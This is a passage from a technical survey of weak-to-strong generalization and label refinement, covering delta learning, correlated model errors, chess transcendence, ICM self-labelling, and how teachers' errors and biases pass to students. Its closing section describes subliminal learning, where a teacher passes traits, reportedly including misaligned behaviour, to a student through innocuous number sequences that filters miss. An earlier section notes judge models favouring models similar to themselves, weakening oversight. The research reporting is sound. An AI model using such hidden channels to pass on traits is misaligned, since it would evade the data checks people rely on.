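Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its skill α is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. A value of 1 means that the model is always right. Preference training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, so errors that the teachers share cancel out. The student can improve if

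(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · ω

where ω measures how far the remaining errors point in the same direction as the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so ω is usually close to zero.

Suppose the teachers' skills are 0.5 and 0.2. A student with a skill of 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, can improve as long as ω is below 0.135. For a student with a skill of 0.95, or about 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.031, so better students are easier to harm. The theorem also requires training to stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' remaining errors. The on-policy distillation method of Yu and colleagues uses the same kind of subtraction, comparing two weak models token by token.

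#### Limits and use in open models

Geng and colleagues trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred over those of another large model. One possible reason is that DPO made both answers in each pair less probable, which is harmful when both are better than the student's own.

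Labelling the larger model's answer as better, without using a judge, also adds noise. These labels matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked this kind of label against gold answers. Most pairs could not be checked, usually because both answers were wrong. Among the rest, the larger model was right in about 85–89% of pairs on agent tasks but only 66–67% on reasoning tasks. In one experiment, preferring a 7B search model to the 3B version lowered the score of the student, Qwen3-8B, by 1.3 points.

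Other follow-up results are mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that training a model to prefer a seven-billion-parameter model's answers over a three-billion-parameter model's improved reasoning about as much as checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gained 3.2 points on average from a mixed preference dataset but only about 0.2 from pairs in which Qwen3 4B's answer was preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's. Training on the difference between two models can also teach traits that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for the tendency to agree with users.

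*Olmo 3* (2025) applied delta learning to a major open model. It built preference data for the reasoning version by pairing preferred answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. This keeps the simple labelling rule, but the preferred answers come from a 32-billion-parameter model rather than a weak teacher. For the version that follows instructions without long reasoning, *Olmo 3* added pairs chosen by a language model judge, and the two kinds of data together worked better than either alone.

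## Whether refined labels can be better than human ones

Most of the experiments so far compared refined labels with gold ones. In practice, the alternative is usually human labels that also contain mistakes, so imperfect refined labels can still be the better choice. They could be better because mistakes from several sources cancel out, because a student model corrects its teacher's mistakes, or because the human labels were poor to begin with.

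### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose five people answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three and exactly four of the five labellers can be right. With 25 such labellers, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

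Now suppose that all five labellers always get the same 60% of the questions right, but the other 40% contain a trap that each labeller avoids only a quarter of the time. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. On the trap questions, the majority is right only 10% of the time. The vote's overall accuracy is therefore 64%, below a single labeller's 70%, and with 25 labellers it falls to 60%.

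Language models are often closer to the trap case, which is why a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. In an extreme example from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Confidence doesn't expose such errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the test had only 46 questions.

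### Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

A model that learns from many people can combine their answers in a kind of vote, even if no one designed it to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when this lets a model outperform everyone in its training data.

They prove that a model cannot outperform the best player through imitation alone if every player contributes equally to its data. A model that fits this data perfectly chooses each move with a probability equal to the average across the players. Its expected score is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's.

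It helps to lower the sampling temperature τ, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the players choose the best move in a position 40% of the time and each of six other moves 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, it plays that move 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06), or 73%, of the time, and this share approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

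To test this, the researchers trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. The training data contained the games as text, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a certain limit, then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the below-1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

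The model limited to players rated below 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger players' moves varied less. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. They also caution that a model's removal of errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could.

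*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the same effect on facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts each knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model that learned from 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts did not need to be right more than half the time, because their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was still the most common.

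Votes can fail when the experts share misconceptions, but a model can still benefit if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both fields, 60% of the statements in the training data are right. If each writes 80% of the texts in their own field, 78% are right (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), and a model can surpass both experts without lowering the temperature.

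Label refinement often uses a single weak teacher instead of a crowd. Zhang and colleagues prove that one expert is enough if its mistakes are random, because the right answer is still the most probable. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, the student needs knowledge from elsewhere to correct it.

### How a student can correct its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how this can happen. They distinguish pseudolabel correction, in which the student is right on examples that the teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples that the teacher did not label.

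Their example is a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if the word "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A review saying that a wonderful film ended a horrible week is therefore wrongly labelled negative.

A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". A student that represents meaning better cannot copy the mistakes so easily, because it tends to give a review and its paraphrases the same answer. Many paraphrases of a wrongly labelled review have the right label, so copying the mistake would mean getting those paraphrases wrong too, which would raise the training loss.

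The theory measures this with an expansion constant c. If the student gives correct and stable answers on a share u of the correctly labelled examples, then more than c · u of the wrongly labelled ones must have a paraphrase among them. For one class, such as all the positive reviews that received a label, the student's error is then at most

d + α(1 − 1.5c) + r · 2α / (1 − 2α)

Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, and r is the share of examples where paraphrasing changes the student's answer. The student can improve on the teacher when c is large and both d and r are small. The theorem also requires α to be below one half.

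Lang and colleagues tested the theory with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The student errors they report are the worst from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion constant (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement with weak labels (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Theoretical limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
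| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews without a weak label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than its teacher on positive ones. The limits in the table come from a tighter version of the formula. If all the student's answers are stable, the simple version gives a limit of 9% for negative reviews (0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27)).

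Coverage expansion matters for filtering because a filter also leaves part of the data without labels. The student's errors of 16% and 29% on unlabelled reviews are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a student may still do better than guessing on examples left out because their labels were uncertain. But this requires the unlabelled reviews to be similar enough to the labelled ones to have paraphrases among the labelled reviews.

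The theory offers little practical help in choosing weak labels. Measuring c required gold labels and paraphrases written by a language model. Finding the set of examples with the lowest expansion is also intractable, so the researchers used an approximate search that could overestimate c.

### When disagreement with the teacher is a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached a simpler result for tasks where the answer is a number. They call the student's average squared distance from the weak labels the misfit, and prove that

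student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. Suppose three questions all have the true answer 10, and the student can only learn to give the same answer to all three. The teacher answers 9, 12 and 12, so its average squared error is (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3. The student comes closest to these labels by answering 11 each time. Its misfit with the teacher's labels is (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, and its error against the true answers is 1, exactly 3 − 2.

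The student has removed the scatter in the teacher's answers but kept their average error of 1. If the teacher had answered 11 every time, the student would have matched it exactly and been no more accurate.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The error is the squared difference between two numbers.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that the average of any two of them is another function it can learn. This holds if only the last linear layer of a network is trained, but generally not if all the weights are.
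- The true function is among them.
- The student has unlimited weak labels and finds the best possible fit to them.

The third assumption is essential. If the true answers in the example were 9, 12 and 12, the teacher would be perfect. The student would still answer 11 and have a misfit of 2, but all of it would now be error. Charikar and colleagues saw this in simulations when they swapped the roles of the strong and weak models. Disagreement alone therefore does not show whether a student is correcting its teacher or failing to learn from it.

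A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, which seem to matter in practice. In one experiment, eight small models each taught a larger model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Subtracting the misfit from each teacher's error correctly identified the teacher with the best student, but it underestimated the error of all eight students. For the best student, it gave 0.90, while the actual error was 1.07. The method also requires the teacher's true error, which has to be calculated from gold labels.

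*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also replaces the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single model, so the theory still describes such a student only loosely.

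### How accurate human labels are

Both theories compare the student with its teacher. Whether the student's labels are better than human ones depends on how often people are wrong, which varies greatly by task. Annotators guessing who wrote blog posts were wrong on 40% of the test pairs, and some of the reference moves in the chess data were worse than the ones marked wrong.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) compares a small model's choices with human ones on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that records which of two chatbot responses crowd workers found more helpful and harmless. The small model, trained on some of the workers' choices, disagreed with them on 39.4% of other pairs. In 44.3% of those disagreements, a large reward model scored the small model's choice higher. The workers therefore chose the lower-scoring response in at least 17% of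 these pairs (0.394 × 0.443). The total would be higher if the workers and the small model both chose the lower-scoring response in some of the pairs where they agreed.

In one case, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human annotator preferred a response that asked whether the user meant nutrients, and the small model preferred one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

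The 17% is not strictly an error rate, because a reward model can be wrong too. Many of the pairs were also close, so some of the apparent errors are disagreements about responses of similar quality. Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge each pair ten times. On pairs where the small model and the workers disagreed, GPT-4 gave its more frequent answer only 66% of the time on average (the minimum possible is 50%), compared with 84% on pairs where they agreed.

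### A small model's preferences against those of crowd workers

Tao and Li then compared the two kinds of label as training data. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of the human data and had it label the rest. They trained student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, some on these labels and others on the crowd workers' labels for the same pairs.

The students trained on weak labels scored as high as the others or higher on the reward model. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it chose each kind of student's response about half the time. The results were similar for summaries of Reddit posts, and nearly as good when OPT-125M was trained on a sixteenth of the data.

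The human labels were better than the small model's when measured by the reward model, although they did not produce better students. The responses that people chose scored about 1.5 points higher than those they rejected, compared with 1.2 points for the small model.

A more likely explanation is that the labels mattered less than the responses. Before DPO, each student learned to imitate the responses marked as preferred, and most responses in the dataset were better than those an untrained student would write. The table shows the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter student's responses.

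| Training pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 2.2 |
| All pairs, with the small model's labels | 4.8 |
| Only pairs on which the small model agreed with people | 4.8 |
| Only pairs on which it disagreed with people | 4.0 |

Labels that contradicted every human choice still gave more than two-thirds of the full improvement. Using a larger model to label the data also made little difference, and GPT-4 with only a prompt did no better than OPT-125M. A comparison with student models trained only to imitate the responses, or trained on random preferences, would show how much the labels contributed.

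### Labels from a model's own consistency

Wen and colleagues, in their work on unsupervised elicitation, removed both the human labeller and the weak teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset so that the labels fit together. The score for a set of labels is

score = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

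The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The penalty rules out trivial solutions such as marking everything true, since "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying" cannot both be true. The constant α balances the sum and the penalty.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

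1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions in the way that gives the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can revisit examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. It took two to four steps per example on average.

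The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on different labels. The type of reference label varies between rows.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Reference labels | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 | Gold answers, with the steps checked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 | Gold answers |
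| Choosing the better Alpaca response | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | One crowd worker per pair |
| Identifying a blog post's author | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 | Information the authors gave about themselves |

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on three tasks, and on the blog posts it did far better than the annotators, who had no special expertise in the task. Its clearest win over human training labels was on Alpaca, but only one person labelled each training pair there, whereas each test label was the majority of four human judgements. Combining several judgements for each training pair would probably have reduced labelling errors and narrowed the gap.

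In the hardest comparison, Wen and colleagues tested ICM against the labels Anthropic collects for its own products. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant from Claude Sonnet 4. On average, this assistant scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

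The reward models themselves were less evenly matched, and careful human labels were still better when there were enough of them. With 5,000 examples each, the human-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance. But a version trained on only 512 human labels did worse than the ICM version with 5,000 unlabelled pairs.

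### What consistency adds and where it fails

Part of ICM's success comes from showing the model what the task looks like. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* repeated the experiments with much simpler methods. Prompting with randomly labelled examples recovered 53–93% of the gap between an untrained model and one given many gold-labelled examples. Repeated fine-tuning, starting from random labels, recovered 62–96% of the gap to fine-tuning on gold labels.

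The labels do matter for the remainder. Wen and colleagues corrupted gold labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and models given these labels did worse than models given ICM's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same when it used ICM to predict how different groups of people answer opinion surveys. ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on one survey collection, compared with 71.2% for the groups' real answers. But they did not significantly improve on the unprompted model for Nigeria or Russia, and they lowered accuracy for Brazil.

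*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) starts from random labels or jumbled reasoning and repeatedly puts the model's most confident answers into its prompt. On 17 classification tasks, Llama-3-8B scored 63.2 with eight of these examples in the prompt and 56.6 with eight gold-labelled ones. With 16 examples, the difference was only 0.3. On mathematics problems, the method beat gold solutions with Llama-3-8B (64.2% against 62.2%) but not with Mistral-7B (49.0% against 53.4%). The gold-labelled classification examples were chosen at random, whereas the method searched the training set for examples the model was confident about, so some of its advantage may come from better examples rather than better labels.

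A consistent set of labels can also follow the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems revealed this preference. Human labels are needed when the target is what particular people want and the model cannot infer it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested less artificial cases. They used several methods, including one that needs less computation than ICM and produces labels of similar accuracy, but did not run ICM itself. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. The task for political statements was to judge factual correctness, but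 nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

The methods also had trouble with rare cases. The researchers had them learn from computer commands, at least 99% of which were safe, then tested whether they could identify malicious ones. The only method that could do this well had learned from gold labels on an easier task, and it worked well only with the larger of the two models. All the methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Combining several methods helped in only some cases.

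### Where human labels still enter

All of these methods depend on human data, because they start from models pretrained on human text or, for chess, on human games. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a store of prior knowledge and favours the labels that are jointly most probable given that knowledge. It therefore calls the full training pipeline "semi-supervised", even though the labelling step uses no human labels.

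Pretraining data may contain the benchmark answers. Wen and colleagues could not check this for Llama, but they changed the format of the questions, and the untrained models scored little better than chance. They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining data did not include the data for the assistant experiment.

Human or gold labels usually enter again later. The table lists where they did so in the published experiments.

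| Method | Use of human or gold labels |
|---|---|
| Neural trust functions | Gold answers to related questions trained the filter, and gold labels for the target data set the number of labels to keep |
| In-context refinement in mathematics | Gold solutions trained the weak teachers |
| Learning from two unlabelled sets | Gold labels supplied the share of positives in each set |
| EM posterior | AI agents developed the method using scores based on gold labels |
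| Iterative label refinement with small models | Gold answers trained the weak teacher and the judge |
| Automated proof labelling | Mathematicians' scores trained the verifier and the meta-verifier |
| OPT-125M's preferences | Crowd workers' choices trained the labeller |
| ICM | People wrote the task descriptions and the rules for contradictions |

Most of these methods reduce the number of human labels needed. A sixteenth of the HH-RLHF data was nearly enough for OPT-125M, and 50 or 100 gold labels were enough to estimate the shares of positives. ICM, however, used no human labels for the training examples. Wen and colleagues also adjusted α based on the speed of the search rather than its accuracy. They still expect people to have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

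Gold labels can also influence which result is reported for a method. Contrast-consistent search, for example, does not determine which end of its direction means "true". When Wen and colleagues compared it with ICM, they reported the more accurate end and the best of the model's layers. Choosing these requires gold labels, so contrast-consistent search had a small advantage that a real user would not have.

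Every comparison in this section relied on gold labels, further human judgements or a trusted reward model to establish which labels were better. This dependence matters most for tasks that people cannot judge. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such a reference, a method could follow the wrong concept and nobody would notice until it caused serious harm.

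## How the teacher's errors pass to the student

Two teachers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions. The first makes its mistakes at random, so it is right about 70% of the time on every kind of question. The second gets every question with a double negative wrong and all the others right.

A student that learns whichever rule fits most of the labels on each kind of question will correct the first teacher's errors. With 11 labels of one kind, the right rule fits most of them 92% of the time, and with 101 it almost always does. The second teacher's labels on double negatives are all wrong, so the student learns to misread double negatives and scores 70%. More labels from this teacher would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule. If the student would score 100% with gold labels,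 PGR is 1 with the first teacher and 0 with the second.

Most teachers fall somewhere in between, and a small difference in where their errors occur can then have a large effect on the student's score. A teacher that is wrong on 53% of the double negatives and 20% of everything else also has an error rate of about 30%. Most of its labels for double negatives are wrong, so the student learns the wrong rule for them and still scores 70%. If the teacher's error rates were 47% and 23%, the student could reach 100%. A pretrained student may also be less likely to learn a wrong rule that conflicts with what it already represents, as the theories in the previous section describe.

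### Why confidence filters miss systematic errors

A teacher's confidence shows how strongly its learned patterns favour an answer, and a wrong rule can favour an answer as strongly as a right one. The second teacher may be just as confident about double negatives as about other questions, and then purity stays at 70% whatever the threshold. If the wrong rule is especially simple, filtering can even lower purity. For example, a filter that keeps 90% of the labels on double negatives and 60% of the rest lowers it to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.27), or 61%.

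*Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that the teacher's errors passed to the student when text classifiers learned from hand-written labelling rules. Filtering the teacher's labels by confidence worked on easy tasks but misled the student on harder ones, because the teacher had already memorised the rules' biases and repeated them with high confidence.

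One remedy corrects the teacher during training. At each step, the method trains a temporary copy of the student for one step on the teacher's labels, measures the copy's loss on a small gold-labelled set, and adjusts the teacher to reduce that loss. It then discards the copy and trains the real student on the adjusted teacher's high-confidence labels. The method matched or outperformed earlier methods on eight benchmarks, improving accuracy by up to 11.4%. It can correct a systematic error only if the gold-labelled set includes the kind of question that the teacher gets wrong.

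### How much of the error students copy

Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student and teacher gave the same answer to new questions. After plain training on the teacher's labels, the two agreed more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, both must be wrong on at least 15%, so the student repeats at least half of the teacher's errors.

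The student copied its teacher more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points to PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires gold labels. The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly on questions the teacher got wrong.

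A student that copies its teacher's errors may still represent the right answers. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the student's hidden states, using gold labels. The classifier's accuracy averaged 72% before the student was trained on the teacher's labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels. Training on the teacher's labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, even though the student repeated some of the teacher's mistakes.

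EleutherAI, an open-source research group, tested several ways to stop the student copying the teacher's errors, with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The researchers started with 25 language datasets and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. Training on the teacher's labels gave a positive PGR on all 21 others. The table shows what each remedy added.

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
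|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Blends the weak label with the student's own firm prediction | Better than plain weak training on 16 of 21 datasets |
| Entropy loss | Does the same with the student's unrounded prediction | No convincing gain |
| Confidence window | Trains only on examples the student is unsure about | No convincing gain |
| Second student | Trains a fresh copy on the first student's labels, twice over | No consistent gain |
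| Probe as filter | Drops the labels that a simple classifier on the student's hidden states disputes most, usually 10% | Poor overall |
| Probe as labeller | Trains the student on that classifier's predictions | Poor overall |
| Probe alone | Uses the classifier in place of a fine-tuned student | Poor overall |

Even the result for the confidence loss is weak evidence. Two tests that account for the size of each improvement and decline gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the declines on the other datasets were probably large compared with the typical improvement. In addition, the second student's baseline already included the confidence loss, which was part of the default training.

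EleutherAI suggests that plain training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Model size may be another reason, since the confidence loss made little difference at comparable sizes in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The probes also learn from the weak labels, so they can miss consistent mistakes, as overlap density can.

### Which errors a student can represent

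Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a more exact account of which errors pass to the student. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear layer on top of fixed representations. Their main result estimates the average squared difference between the answers of a student trained on weak labels and those of the same student trained on gold labels:

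difference ≈ ‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here y is the list of n gold labels. P_w keeps the part of y that the teacher's main representations can express, so (I − P_w)y is the part that the teacher gets wrong. Pₛ then keeps the part of those errors that the student's main representations can express. Only this last part affects the student's answers to new questions, though the student may also memorise the other errors in its training data.

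In one example, the right answer is a number y that varies around zero with a variance of 1. The teacher's representation mixes y with unrelated noise z of the same variance, and the best answer it can give is about 0.6y + 0.49z. Its average squared error is 0.4² + 0.49², or 0.40. The student represents y but not z, so it learns 0.6y, and its average squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. The student avoids the teacher's random error but still underestimates the magnitude of y, as the teacher does.

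The formula also implies that a richer representation can make a student worse. If this student had a separate representation of z, it could reproduce 0.6y + 0.49z exactly, and its error would be 0.40, the same as the teacher's. A capable student may therefore copy its teacher's mistakes when it can represent whatever causes them.

Calculating the difference requires gold labels, but Xue and colleagues derive an upper limit that depends mainly on the two models' representations. They tested this measure with 150 small transformers teaching a model of molecules, 22 embedding models teaching a stronger one, and 28 language models teaching Qwen-7B. It correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings, even though Qwen-7B's training changed the whole model, not just a linear layer. The measure could help researchers choose a teacher when no gold labels exist. But it allows for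 the worst possible set of labels, so it may overestimate the error on a particular task.

### When models make the same mistakes

A second model can catch a teacher's systematic errors only if it doesn't share them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' answers coincide beyond what their accuracies would lead one to expect:

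similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. The measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of two-choice questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time and are both wrong on 1% of the questions, so each catches 90% of the other's mistakes. If their similarity is 0.5, they agree 91% of the time and are both wrong on 5.5%, so each catches 45% of the other's mistakes, even though their accuracy is the same as before.

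Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Models also judged similar models too favourably. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This bias could affect iterative label refinement, because a judge that resembles the weak teacher may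 favour the teacher's answers.

Greater similarity was also associated with smaller gains from weak training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and the student's gain was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so much of the original correlation reflected that difference.

Dissimilar teachers may help because they know things the student doesn't. On questions the teacher got right and the gold-trained strong model got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of it may be chance, since on a two-choice question any answer that differs from a wrong one is right. They also note that their results are correlations, because they had no way to make a model less similar to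 others without making it less capable.

### Bias against groups of people

Social bias is a systematic error that affects particular people. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues tested whether it passes from a weak teacher with 14 million parameters to a strong student with 410 million. The models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women that a model predicted to be high earners.

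After plain weak training, the student was about as unfair as its teacher. The researchers then penalized the teacher during training for predictions that varied with sex. This made both models fairer, but the student became fairer than its teacher only when its own training included the penalty too. The penalty reduced unfairness by up to 3 percentage points, or 60%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

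This measure doesn't separate the teacher's errors from real differences in the data. More men than women in the census earned over $50,000, so even a model that predicted every income correctly would count as unfair. The experiment shows that weak training preserves a disparity, but it doesn't show that the weak teacher created it.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied errors on under-represented groups. In one of their datasets of face photographs, age and gender go together in all but 0.5% of the original training images. A teacher trained on such data can learn to judge one by the other and then make more mistakes on the exceptions.

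The student improved on its teacher when its images had the same imbalance as the teacher's. Surprisingly, it improved less when its images were more balanced, likely because the biased teacher mislabeled many of the additional exceptions. In a simplified case of the researchers' theory, this error grows with the square of the difference between the shares of exceptions in the teacher's and student's datasets. A difference of 30 percentage points therefore causes nine times as much error as a difference of 10 points.

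As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after weak training, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose by a relative average of 21% on a set of bird photographs but only 4% on the faces. When the teacher is biased and the images are balanced, the method works partly by dropping exceptions from the training set, which removes many of the teacher's wrong labels but also examples of the group the teacher had learned too little about.

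Studies of ordinary distillation, in which the student is not the stronger model, have found similar effects. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a student that classified faces about equally well across racial groups learned from a teacher that was more accurate overall but worse on one group. The student's accuracy improved on average, but less for that group, which made the student unfair. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify the bias that remains in a partly corrected teacher.

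### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, using teachers and students that shared a base model. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

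1. They gave a model an instruction that it loved a certain animal or person. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers, 30,000 times in all.
3. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted lists of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of these.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trained on the lists.
5. The researchers asked this student about its favourites. They compared it with a control student, which had learned from numbers written by a model without the instruction.

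In the most extreme case, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control's, with an AUC of 0.53. A filter that looks for wrong or suspicious labels would find nothing to remove. In the original study, teachers also passed on misaligned behaviour, and the data included code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

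The effect was uneven. It was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal when it was, for example, the elephant or the dog.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. LoRA, a common way to save memory, leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments. Its rank determines how complex the adjustments can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

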